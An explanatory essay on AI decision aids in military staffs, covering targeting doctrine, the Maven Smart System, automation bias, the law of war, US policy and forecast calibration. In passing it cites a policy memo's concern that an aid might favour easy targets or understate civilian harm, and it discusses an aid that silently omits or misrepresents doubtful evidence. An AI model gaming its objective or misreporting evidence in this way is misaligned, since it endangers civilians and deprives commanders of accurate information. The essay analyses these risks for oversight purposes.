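# How AI Decision Aids Should Behave in Military Command Staffs

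## What AI decision aids do in a military staff

An AI decision aid in a military headquarters is software that analyses information and makes recommendations to an officer, who may accept or reject them. Much of the literature calls it an AI decision-support system, or AI-DSS. Trabucco and Larsen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control*, apply that name to systems that display, combine or analyse data and in some cases also recommend or predict. An AI-DSS does not fire weapons, which distinguishes it from an autonomous weapon, the main subject of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. It influences what the commander believes about the battlefield and which options the commander sees before any weapon is fired. Most of the public documents on these systems are American, as is the best-known system.

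A commander is the officer who holds authority over a force and answers for what it does. The staff are the officers and analysts who gather information, plan and advise. The U.S. Army's *ATP 5-0.2-1*, a staff guide from December 2020, describes their job as helping the commander understand situations, make and carry out decisions, control operations and judge progress. The commander can overrule the staff, and the guide's introduction describes long nights at the map ending with "hard work reversed by a commander's instinct". In a joint headquarters, which combines several services, the J-2 section handles intelligence, the J-3 operations and the J-5 longer-range plans. A military lawyer, the staff judge advocate, advises on the law of war and on the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when a force may use its weapons.

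### How a staff plans

The U.S. Army plans using the military decision-making process, which Army Study Guide's *Military Decision Making Process MDMP* outlines in seven steps. First, the headquarters receives a mission. In mission analysis, the staff works out what the mission requires, what forces it has and what it does not know. The commander gives guidance, including how much risk to accept, and states an intent, which covers the key tasks and the end state (the conditions that should hold when the operation is over). The staff then develops courses of action, each a candidate plan for the whole mission.

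The next step is course-of-action analysis, usually called wargaming, in which officers play each plan through against the enemy's likely moves. According to Small Wars Journal's *Wargaming*, it should produce refined plans and a synchronisation matrix, a chart of how friendly units act together in time and space against a given enemy plan. The staff then compares the courses of action, the commander approves one, and the staff writes the orders.

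Staff work is less orderly in practice, according to *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (Harrell, 2026), which reports what Army observers see when division headquarters train for large-scale combat. One cell runs the current fight, another refines the plan for the next, and a third, with nine authorised posts, plans the fight beyond that. A well-manned plans cell needs about two days for the full process. Many divisions try to develop and wargame a plan in the same meeting, which fails because the wargame needs a finished plan. In the typical daily schedule, a concept goes straight from development to targeting with no wargame. This matters to buyers of planning software because a tool that drafts options faster helps with a step that staffs already complete, but not with the wargame, the skipped step that would expose a bad option.

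### The targeting cycle

Targeting runs alongside planning and has its own procedure. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) divides it into six phases, some of which can overlap.

1. The commander sets objectives, priorities among kinds of target, and rules on who may approve what.
2. Analysts study the adversary's systems (air defence, say, or fuel supply), pick out the parts whose loss would matter, and open an electronic folder on each. Candidates that pass the required checks go onto target lists, from which the staff drafts a single list in order of priority.
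3. Specialists match weapons to targets and estimate the harm to civilians and civilian property.
4. The commander approves, rejects or amends the draft list, and subordinate headquarters assign forces to it.
5. Units plan their missions, confirm that each target still matters and is where the folder places it, and strike.
6. Analysts assess the damage and recommend further strikes if needed.

Phase 2 includes two important checks, vetting and validation. Vetting examines whether the intelligence is accurate and current, and whether the building or vehicle has the function on record. Doctrine makes vetting optional. The commander requests it for targets with a high risk of misidentification or a possible civilian use, since vetting every target would overwhelm the intelligence agencies. Their assessment informs the commander of the risk and uncertainty but is not binding. In validation, a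 board checks that the target complies with the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. The staff must also keep an up-to-date no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals, schools and embassies. On civilian harm, the doctrine adds that nobody may decide on a strike solely by "a mechanistic or numeric process".

Planned targets move through this process at the pace of the planning. A target that turns up during the current day's operations goes through a compressed sequence (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess) under the same general standards, but often with less information on file. Machine speed is most useful to staffs in these cases, when they also have the least time to check the output.

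### The Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System is the United States military's main software for this work. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to apply AI to drone video. Google left the project in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over as the main contractor. The system had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, according to James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). The Pentagon's AI chief says in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) that the system has replaced "six, eight, ten" older ones. NATO bought a version in 2025.

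The oldest function of AI decision aids is intelligence fusion, which combines reports from many sensors and sources into one picture for mission analysis and the early phases of targeting. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, gives the fullest public description. Maven takes in satellite and drone imagery, radar, intercepted signals and documents. U.S. Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, fed its version from 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models search the imagery for objects such as vehicles. The analyst sees a map, along with video in which a yellow box marks each possible target, and can confirm or correct the label. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first led Project Maven, recalled that before such tools analysts spent 97 percent of their time gathering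 data and 3 percent analysing it.

Fusion is useful, but it can hide how old the data is. A single map can show a years-old record with the same symbol as an image taken that morning, a weakness that is relevant to the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran. The detections also vary in quality. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that soldiers noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it. They could do this because the programme ran in 90-day cycles of development, testing and feedback, which let soldiers consult the engineers directly.

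Targeting recommendation belongs to phases 2 to 4 of the cycle. It uses detections, the positions and limits of friendly forces, and data on nearby civilian populations to produce a ranked set of strike options. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, which CSIS describes, a user clicks on a detected target, compares the available aircraft or other weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the strike, and watches the result on the same screen. Whoever chose the columns in that comparison has already influenced which option the user will pick. Time and fuel are easy to rank by, but the demonstration, as CSIS describes it, has no column for how old the target's identification is.

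Course-of-action planning is the least documented of Maven's uses. The inputs are the mission, the commander's guidance and the fused picture, and the output is a set of candidate plans. Palantir's 2023 demonstration, which illustrated planned features, showed an analyst typing questions to an AI assistant, receiving proposed courses of action, and sending parts of the plan forward from the same window. The term "course of action" can also mislead, because its meaning varies. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), when Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in March 2026 that Maven generates courses of action, he meant directions of attack and munitions for strike units. An Army planner uses the term to mean a scheme for the whole mission, which still has to be tested in a wargame.

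Palantir's software now connects Maven to a large language model, a system trained on text that answers questions in ordinary prose. Anthropic's Claude was the model in use when the Iran war began, before a contract dispute led the Pentagon to seek replacements. Users can query documents they upload and build assistants for particular tasks. Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief, told the journalist Katrina Manson that the models help analysts interpret an enemy's intent and find patterns across thousands of detections. When a model sums up thousands of detections in a paragraph, analysts have no single image to check it against, as they would for a single yellow box.

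Accounts differ on how much the language model contributes to targeting. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* describes Claude as an interface that coordinates Maven's other parts and does not itself recommend targets. Klare writes that the combined system generates target lists by type and ranks them by strategic importance. These accounts may both be right if the model passes an officer's question to other software and returns the ranked answer. The officer would then read the ranking in the model's words and could not easily tell which component had produced it. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) says it is unclear exactly how American forces use Maven in Iran. Defense One also notes that Pentagon policy still requires people to select every target.

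### The published figures

CSIS states that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, ten times what was possible before, but gives no source for the number. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* attributes a first-day count of 1,000 to Central Command. Harper reports that Stanley gave a total of 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. A White House accounting in April gave the same total. These counts of targets struck do not show how many of the targets Maven proposed, how many proposals officers rejected, or how many identifications were wrong.

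The other famous figure, which is older, comes from exercises. Probasco found that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven with roughly 20 people, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. Her team interviewed participants between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one exercise in a series that progresses from simulations to live fire at practice targets. The comparison is good evidence that the software saves labour but weak evidence about judgement, because a practice range does not test whether staff notice that civilians have recently moved into a target area. CSIS maintains that the speed does not reduce analytical rigour, but cites no measurement of rigour.

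Army leaders want even faster decision-making, with 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to leave a target alone. If a cell of 20 people divided those evenly, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

### Trusting the aid too much or too little

At that pace, the officer's habits of trust matter as much as the software's accuracy. Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. It produces errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice. For example, an aid might label a line of water tankers as fuel trucks for a missile unit, and a targeting officer might nominate them as targets even though the drone video on the next screen shows villagers queuing with buckets. Automation bias also produces errors of omission, in which a person misses something because the machine did not flag it. An analyst who looks only at flagged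 vehicles may overlook boats gathering on a riverbank, and the staff may then wargame its plan without considering that the enemy could cross the river.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, in which people reject a machine's advice when it is right or more reliable than the alternative. A logistics planner who once saw the aid misjudge a bridge might reject all its travel times and return to their own less accurate estimates.

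Klare uses "automation bias" to mean any increased reliance on AI targeting, which is too broad. An officer who relies heavily on an aid that is nearly always right is not making a mistake. Reliance becomes a problem when it no longer matches the aid's accuracy, and a general order to trust the machine less would reduce over-reliance but worsen under-reliance. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, whom Klare quotes, says automation bias could reduce the approval of targets to "a mere formality".

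### What alignment means for a staff tool

In AI research, alignment means getting a system to do what the people responsible for it actually want. A staff tool is aligned if it serves the commander's intent, stays within the law, and accurately reports what is known. American doctrine already expects this of people and divides the work among them. The commander supplies the intent in phase 1, a board checks the law in validation, and intelligence agencies state the uncertainty in vetting. Software that handles everything from detection to ranked options on one screen combines these jobs, and it can easily serve the commander's intent while neglecting the legal check and the uncertainty.

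Serving a commander's intent takes more than working through requests. The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell targeting staffs to aim at effects that further the commander's objectives "rather than simply servicing a list of targets". Defense One cites Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*, who saw that fault in the Iran campaign. He saw operational excellence but no causal mechanism linking the targets to the aims of the war.

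The obligations can also conflict. Imagine a commander who wants a corridor through enemy air defences open by four in the morning, and asks the aid for the ten sites to strike. Nine are well-documented radar and missile positions. The tenth is a walled yard where a sensor picked up a radar signal once, two days ago, and where yesterday's imagery shows civilian lorries. Striking the yard could serve the commander's purpose, since one working battery could bring down an aircraft. But the rules of engagement in this case require positive identification, and a single old signal does not provide it. A truthful answer would list the nine targets, explain why the yard was left out, and propose the reconnaissance flight that might settle the question before four. An aid built only to satisfy the request would instead list the yard tenth and display it like the rest. If the aid were built only to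 avoid unlawful strikes, it would omit the yard without comment, and the commander would send crews down the corridor without knowing that a working battery might still be there.

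## What law and doctrine ask of commanders who use AI advice

If the commander who wanted the air corridor had struck the walled yard and killed the lorry drivers, investigators would have examined the decisions of the commander and the officers who planned the strike, but they could not have charged the software. Almost every legal and military text relevant to AI advice places its duties on people. A few also specify what a tool must record or show its users, and those passages matter most to people who buy or test decision aids.

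### The law of armed conflict

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified it but accepts distinction, proportionality and precaution as binding law. Distinction requires forces to direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage the attacker expects. Precaution, in Article 57, requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective, and to call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not one. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances at the time. A staff with a day to spare can fly another reconnaissance mission, while one under missile fire may have only the records already in front of it.

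Article 57 addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack". In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), Anna Rosalie Greipl, a researcher at the Geneva Academy, calls this one of the few provisions that visibly assume a human decision-maker. Read literally, the phrase covers planners as well as commanders. An intelligence officer who passes on a target nominated by AI without checking it may therefore breach Article 57 before the commander sees the target list.

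A commander can be wrong without breaking the law. In the Galić case (2003), about the shelling and sniping of Sarajevo, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, would have expected. Lawyers call this the reasonable-commander test. An AI aid can make it harder to decide what information was available. Suppose the aid's database records that an identification is four years old, but the strike screen leaves the date out. The commander's lawyer could argue that nobody could have found the date in the two minutes before the decision, and the prosecutor could answer that a reasonable commander would have asked for it. The test does not specify how thoroughly a commander should question a machine's recommendation. That depends partly on what commanders generally know about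 the faults of such tools.

The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion site, describes a similar case. A commander has ninety seconds to decide on a strike that an ally's model has recommended with a stated confidence of 0.94. The legal adviser has thirty of those seconds, and the commander has never met the analysts who built the file. All three rules apply, but published Australian doctrine does not settle how they apply to AI advice, so the commander invents a procedure on the spot.

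A confidence score does not relieve the commander of the duty to verify. It usually reflects how strongly the model favours a label given the data it received, so an outdated record can produce a high score as easily as a current one.

Greipl's deeper objection is that the law rests on the assumption that a rational officer controls a neutral tool. That assumption can fail with software that flags people as threats by how they walk. A civilian with a disability may move in ways absent from the training data, and an officer who already expects an enemy there is unlikely to question the software if it flags that civilian. Greipl thinks that requiring officers to engage critically with the output would help but probably not be enough, because developers build assumptions into the system long before an officer sees it.

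### Human control and human judgment

The British organisation Article 36 introduced the term "meaningful human control" to the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013. It requires that people understand a use of force and can direct or stop it. According to The Cove, 42 states backed the term in a joint statement to the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons in September 2025. Australia did not join them, and has instead co-sponsored working papers with the United States and Britain.

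The American standard, set by Directive 3000.09, is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon issued the directive in November 2012 and updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The word "appropriate" lets the level vary, so a ship's automatic defence against incoming missiles can involve less human judgment than a raid on a town. It also makes compliance hard to check. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the requirement has lacked a clear definition.

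Britain uses both sets of terms. JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's 2024 rulebook on AI, calls for "appropriate human oversight", while its wider policy refers to meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". The Cove treats the wordings as closely related because the same law of armed conflict underlies them all.

Both standards come from arguments about weapons that might fire without a person. A tool that only advises appears to meet either one automatically, because an officer approves each strike and can always decline. The American wording, which refers to judgment rather than control, may still be the more demanding of the two for decision aids. An officer who approves fifty nominations in an hour without opening a single target folder has some control, because the officer could stop any of those strikes, but exercises almost no judgment. Advice leaves the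 officer's power to decline intact but changes how much thought goes into each decision. A strict reading of "meaningful" control would also catch this officer, who did not understand what the strikes would hit. Neither standard sets a minimum time, a required check or any other measure that an inspector could apply.

### Whether Directive 3000.09 reaches a tool that advises

The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems and expressly excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 revision, told reporters that the directive concerns autonomous weapons, which are "certainly not synonymous with artificial intelligence" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

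Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a 2026 policy memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, that this exclusion leaves a serious gap. Policymakers have paid little attention to decision aids because the tools seem to leave judgment with a person. In practice, they argue, an aid shapes the options before the officer sees them, and the officer has little time to verify the result. An aid might learn to favour targets that are easy to confirm over targets that matter, or it might understate civilian harm because a true estimate would complicate the mission. Researchers have seen faults like these in experiments with advanced models. Rosen and Anderson-Samways consider them plausible in military systems but document no wartime case.

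The directive's boundary is less clear than the memo suggests. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system includes weapon systems that identify possible targets, cue them to an operator or rank those already selected. If a missile battery's software ranks targets for its crew, the directive covers it. The directive probably does not cover headquarters software that displays the same ranking, because that software is not part of a weapon. Whether this exclusion applies to Maven is arguable, since its users order strikes from the same screen in demonstrations. The directive does not define "weapon system" and refers readers to a separate Pentagon dictionary.

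CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes to close the gap by defining autonomous weapons to include software that fuses sensor feeds and directs strikes, as well as the drones it commands. But the definition covers only agents that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, so it would exclude an aid that waits for an officer's approval, however heavily the officer relied on the aid's ranking. Rosen and Anderson-Samways would instead expand the directive to include guidelines for AI advice. They want a named person in the chain of command to be accountable for each engagement that involves AI target generation, and they want people to carefully review each AI-generated target at every stage of the targeting cycle.

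The second proposal would take a lot of staff time. If "every stage" means the six phases of the joint targeting cycle, and if AI had generated all of the roughly 340 targets a day in the Iran war, staffs would have had to do about 2,000 careful reviews a day. They would have had to hire many more reviewers or strike fewer targets. Supporters of the proposal might accept fewer strikes, but that conflicts with the military's purpose in buying the software.

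The Pentagon holds that existing rules already bind the human. In *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, by the news outlet NOTUS, a defence official said that responsibility for lawful use lies with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". The official is right about who answers for a strike. Article 57 applies whether a target came from a satellite analyst or a language model, and joint doctrine separately requires a board to check each target against the law and the rules of engagement. A second body of law for AI advice could even blur responsibility if officers came to believe that a certified tool had done the checking for them.

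The answer is weaker as an account of how officers are to meet their duties. Officers need to know how old an image is before a strike, and liability afterward does not give them that information. Doctrine does not ensure they get it either, because it makes vetting, the check on whether intelligence is current, optional. That choice is relevant to the Minab strike, which reportedly relied on outdated data. The directive itself accepts that people's ability to meet their duties depends on design. For weapons, it requires interfaces that trained operators can readily understand and data sources that relevant personnel can audit and explain. Officers who choose targets from a headquarters screen need the same things, and no argument about responsibility justifies limiting these requirements to weapons.

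Some general duties do apply to headquarters software. The Pentagon's AI ethical principles of February 2020, which the directive reprints, cover all of the department's AI capabilities. They require that personnel understand the technology, that its methods and data sources be auditable, and that the department give each system well-defined uses and test it within them. If an aid's defined uses covered only deserts and the department tested it on desert imagery, using it in a dense city would arguably conflict with the last requirement. The principles set no standard for how an aid should present a doubtful recommendation.

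Legal review is another possible route. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review new weapons, means and methods of warfare. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to review decision aids as a "means or method". The Cove also raises the question, which scholars still debate, of whether a state should repeat the review when a vendor updates, retrains or replaces the underlying model. A review at purchase reveals little about an aid whose language model has since changed, and the Pentagon's search for replacements for Claude makes such changes likely.

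President Trump ordered a revision of the directive on June 5, 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, and required yearly reviews after that. No revised text was public as of early December, although the Pentagon could have issued one without announcing it. The memorandum also provides for a classified annex, so some of the rules may stay secret. Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not greatly worried about possible changes, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons, but he saw a chance for Congress to require by law that humans make decisions about force.

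### Allied and international texts

NATO's principles for responsible use of AI, adopted in October 2021 and revised in July 2024, cover AI applications generally, so they apply to planning tools as well as drones. They call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and for clear human responsibility. JSP 936 likewise governs AI across British defence. The allied texts therefore avoid the American gap in scope, but their wording is as general as that of the American principles. A staff officer could not tell from such wording whether a screen may hide the age of an identification.

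The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. It is not legally binding, but the states that endorse it agree to train the people who use or approve military AI, so that they understand its limits and can reduce the risk of automation bias. Directive 3000.09 requires similar training for weapons, though it does not use the term "automation bias". Training is useful, but an officer who knows that a tool can be wrong still needs some sign of which recommendation to doubt.

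The UN expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons deals with lethal autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without human intervention. Any rule it writes against automation bias would apply to the operators of those weapons. States would have to widen the group's mandate before its rules could cover tools that only advise.

The International Committee of the Red Cross has long argued for a human-centred approach, in which AI supports the people who make legal judgements and does not replace them. Its blog has published more detailed warnings from outside writers. Klaus, in *Transcending weapon systems*, suggests that decision aids may deserve even closer scrutiny than autonomous weapons because they influence orders to both human soldiers and machines. Klaus also argues that once fast answers become normal in a headquarters, colleagues expect speed, and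 an officer who stops to verify an output risks their impatience or even bullying. A legal right to decline a recommendation is worth less in such a staff. Klaus argues from how organisations behave and offers no measurements, but training individual officers would not remove this pressure.

### The rule that purchased AI be "truth-seeking"

One American rule applies to the model's output. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that sets conditions for the large language models federal agencies buy. Much of it concerns political neutrality, but *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that it also requires models to be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, and to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory".

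On paper, the order therefore requires a purchased language model to acknowledge uncertainty. If one report puts troops in a compound and a later one puts families there, an officer who asks whether it is still a barracks should get an answer that mentions both reports. But the duty applies only to language models, so it does not cover the vision model that draws a box around a vehicle or an ordinary program that ranks strike options. The order also directed the White House budget office to make exceptions, where appropriate, for language models in national security systems, which under American law include systems used for the command and control of forces.

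On October 20, 2026, John Tenaglia, a senior Pentagon procurement official, sent acquisition leaders a memo on how to apply the order. The memo states that compliance is mandatory and supplies templates for solicitations and contracts, which each part of the department may adapt to its own context and level of risk. Under the templates, as Harper describes them, vendors submit documents to show compliance. Harper mentions no test of whether a model actually reports uncertainty when the evidence conflicts, and no standard for how accurately it must do so. A model that ended every answer with "this information may be incomplete" would arguably satisfy the wording but give the commander nothing to act on.

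The memo's attachment also acknowledges that the amount of information will vary with the contractor's distance from the model's developer. In Maven, for example, Palantir supplies the software and another company trains the language model. The Pentagon may therefore know least about a model's honesty when it buys the model as part of another company's product. The order gives procurement officers a legal basis for requiring models to express uncertainty honestly, but the officers still have to write that requirement into the contract and devise a test for it.

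### Faster adoption and the 2027 defence bill

Other orders call for faster adoption of AI. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called for an "AI-first" force, in a memorandum that NOTUS quotes. NSPM-11 directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to deployment and make the most advanced models available without delay. It also rescinds the previous national security memorandum on AI and its accompanying guidance.

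NSPM-11 requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and to operate within the law. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor and correct a system's operation and outcomes, and steerability as the ability to shape its behaviour towards given objectives. Both properties support the commander's authority over the tool, but neither requires the tool to give the commander unwelcome information. Reliability comes closer, but an aid that misstates its evidence fails that condition only if accurate reporting is one of its requirements.

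In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence authorization bill for 2027 that largely adopts a proposal on military AI by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. According to the Office of Senator Coons' *RAIDA One Pager* (2026), the proposal would direct the Pentagon to use AI as widely as practicable, sort systems into two tiers of risk, and ensure that operators can monitor a system, detect unintended behaviour and switch it off. The committee's text would also require records of the data and logic behind target selection and create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association.

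Whether the bill would govern advice depends on its exact wording. NOTUS describes a ban on using AI to *plan* attacks without appropriate human judgment, which would plainly cover planning tools. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes a ban on using AI to *apply lethal force* without such judgment, which might not cover a tool that only recommends. NOTUS also notes that the bill does not explain what the human judgment would look like.

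The duty to keep records would help with decision aids under either reading. An off switch is less useful because it stops a weapon in flight but does nothing about a recommendation that an officer has already accepted. The repository could be valuable if near misses included bad nominations that an officer caught, since nobody has published a count of these. The Pentagon's testing office would check that systems work in realistic conditions, but this year's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

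On July 17, Representatives Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs introduced a separate House bill on targeting advice. Commanders would have to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source for the first five years, with an exemption for missile defence, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Of the proposals before Congress, this one would do most to stop unchecked machine outputs from feeding into one another. Its effect would depend on what counts as a "non-AI source". If a vision model flags a building and an analyst then examines the original photograph, a human has checked the target, but only against the same evidence. A drone flight or an informant's report would be more independent. When a system combines many data feeds, an officer may not know which of them AI has already processed.

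None of this had become law by the autumn. The committee sent the Senate bill to the floor by 18 votes to 9, and the House committee approved its own version by 44 to 12, according to MeriTalk. Both chambers then had to pass their bills and agree on a common text. In late October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to include robust limits.

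### Duties that a buyer can write into the tool

Commanders cannot hand some duties to software. Only a person can be held responsible for an attack, and the law leaves it to people to weigh civilian deaths against military advantage, without giving them a common unit for comparing the two. Other duties depend on information that the tool holds, and a buyer can turn these into requirements for the tool.

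| Duty in the texts | Where it comes from | What the tool would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the target | Article 57; the House bill would add a non-AI source | Show the sources behind each nomination, their dates, and which of them AI produced or labelled |
| Call off an attack when the facts change | Article 57 | Alert everyone who received a recommendation when new data undermines it |
| Acknowledge uncertainty | The 2025 procurement order, for language models | State which evidence is missing or contradictory, next to the recommendation |
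| Seek a person's input when the system cannot stay within its limits | Directive 3000.09, for weapons only | Hand the question back when a request falls outside the uses for which the buyer tested the tool |
| Keep an auditable record | The Pentagon's ethical principles; the Senate draft | Log the data, the model version, the reasoning and what the officer saw |

The first three rows have the firmest basis because a binding rule supports each one. The fourth is adapted from a rule for weapons. The directive requires a weapon to stop or obtain more input from its operator if it cannot complete an engagement as its commander intended, and the same logic suits a tool that cannot answer a question reliably.

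The Cove suggests how a staff could use such outputs under pressure. The operator would read out the recommendation, its confidence score, the model's name and a flag for the data's origin, and the commander would acknowledge each one before authorising the strike. The legal adviser would first ask whether the force could identify the target as lawful on evidence independent of the AI. An officer can answer that only if the tool keeps its own inferences separate from the reports they rest on.

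The requirements in the table do not cover dissent. Neither Directive 3000.09 nor NSPM-11 requires an aid to tell a commander that a plan rests on a false assumption or appears unlawful. Human officers must refuse clearly unlawful orders, and commanders expect their staff to raise concerns well before that point. When software takes over part of the staff's work, no one takes on the duty to raise those concerns unless the buyer assigns it.

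## How a decision aid should state uncertainty

The American order on purchased language models requires them to acknowledge uncertainty but sets no standard for doing so accurately. Forecasters use a standard called calibration. An aid is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence are true. One recommendation is not enough to judge this. If an aid gives a building an 80% chance of being military and it turns out to be a bakery, the estimate may have been poor, or it may be one of the roughly two in ten such claims that a calibrated aid would get wrong. A tester needs many claims and must find out afterwards which were true. Such testing is especially important for language models, which can produce "80%" as easily as any other phrase.

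### Calibration and the Brier score

A calibrated aid can still be useless. Suppose half the sites in an area are military and an aid gives every site a 50% chance of being military. The aid is perfectly calibrated, but it does not help a commander choose among the sites. A useful aid must also discriminate, which means giving higher probabilities to the military sites than to the others.

The Brier score measures both qualities. For each claim, the tester takes the stated probability as a decimal, subtracts 1 if the claim was true or 0 if it was false, and squares the result. The score is the average of these squared errors, so lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. The table compares three invented aids that each assess 100 sites, of which 50 are military.

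| Aid | Stated chance of being military | Sites that were military | Discrimination | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% for all 100 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| B | 90% for 50 sites, 10% for the other 50 | 45 and 5 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.09 |
| C | 99% for 50 sites, 1% for the other 50 | 35 and 15 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.29 |

*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) uses a formula that relates the columns. The Brier score equals the variability of the cases, minus discrimination, plus calibration error. Variability is the share of true claims times the share of false ones, here 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's actual rate and the overall rate. Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the group's actual rate.

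Aid C's estimates are informative, since its first group contains more than twice as many military sites as its second. But its probabilities are so exaggerated that it scores worse than Aid A, which does not distinguish between sites at all. If Aid C had given 70% for the first group and 30% for the second, it would have scored 0.21.

Scores from different places are not comparable. Where only 5% of buildings are military, an aid that gives every building a 5% chance of being military gets a good score of 0.05 without distinguishing military buildings from the rest. Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, compare this to weather forecasting, where a good score is easier to get in Phoenix than in St. Louis because the weather in St. Louis is more changeable. A buyer should therefore test competing aids on the same cases and ask for separate measures of discrimination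 and calibration. Tetlock and Mellers also point out that the score penalises overprediction and underprediction equally. In targeting, overprediction may kill civilians and underprediction may leave a missile battery working, so a buyer also needs a count of each.

### Base rates, repeated sources and old records

An aid can only be calibrated if it turns its evidence into a probability correctly. Three invented examples show where this goes wrong.

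Suppose a district has 1,000 buildings, of which 50 are military. An aid flags 90% of the military buildings and 5% of the 950 civilian ones. It therefore flags 45 military buildings and, on average, 47.5 civilian ones, so only about 49% of the flagged buildings are military. The vendor could truthfully advertise that the aid finds 90% of military buildings and clears 95% of civilian ones, and many officers would take this to mean that a flag is right at least nine times in ten.

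How often a flag is right depends on the base rate, the share of all buildings in the area that are military. If half the buildings were military, the same flag would be right about 95% of the time. An aid that performs well on a test range full of targets may therefore be wrong about half its flags in a town, even if its software works equally well in both places.

Suppose a second report, with the same error rates, also identifies one of the flagged buildings as military. If the errors in the two reports are independent, the second report would flag 90% of the 45 military buildings (40.5) and 5% of the 47.5 civilian ones (about 2.4), so a building flagged by both has about a 94% chance of being military. But if the second report repeats the first, it flags all 92.5 buildings again and the chance stays at 49%. Staff can't tell which case applies from a screen that only shows "two sources".

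Fusion software must trace each report to the original image, intercept or witness, and count each origin once. Reports with separate origins can still share an error. If a vision model mistakes grain silos for fuel tanks, it will probably make the same mistake in photographs taken on different days. An older American system for grading reports had a similar weakness. Its top grade, which Sherman Kent quotes in *Words of Estimative Probability*, went to content "confirmed by other independent or reliable sources". Because of the "or", a reliable agency could confirm a report by repeating it.

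The third example concerns the age of a record, reportedly a factor in the Minab strike. Suppose analysts were 98% sure that a site was military when they made the record, and that 3% of such sites become civilian each year. If nobody rechecks the site and no civilian site becomes military, the probability that it is military after seven years is 0.98 × 0.97⁷, or about 79%. In a list of 100 such sites, about 21 would now be civilian or would never have been military, compared with two when the list was new. Software that displays the stored figure will still show 98%.

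The result depends heavily on the yearly rate at which sites change. At 10% a year, the same record would be only 47% likely to still be correct. A staff that doesn't know the rate for a particular city can estimate it by rechecking a sample of old records. Adjusting the original figure with even a rough estimate is better than displaying it unchanged, since it would hold only if sites never changed.

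### How intelligence services express doubt

Intelligence agencies had trouble stating uncertainty long before they had software to help. In March 1951, an American intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". A State Department official asked Kent, who sat on the board that issued it, what odds the board meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

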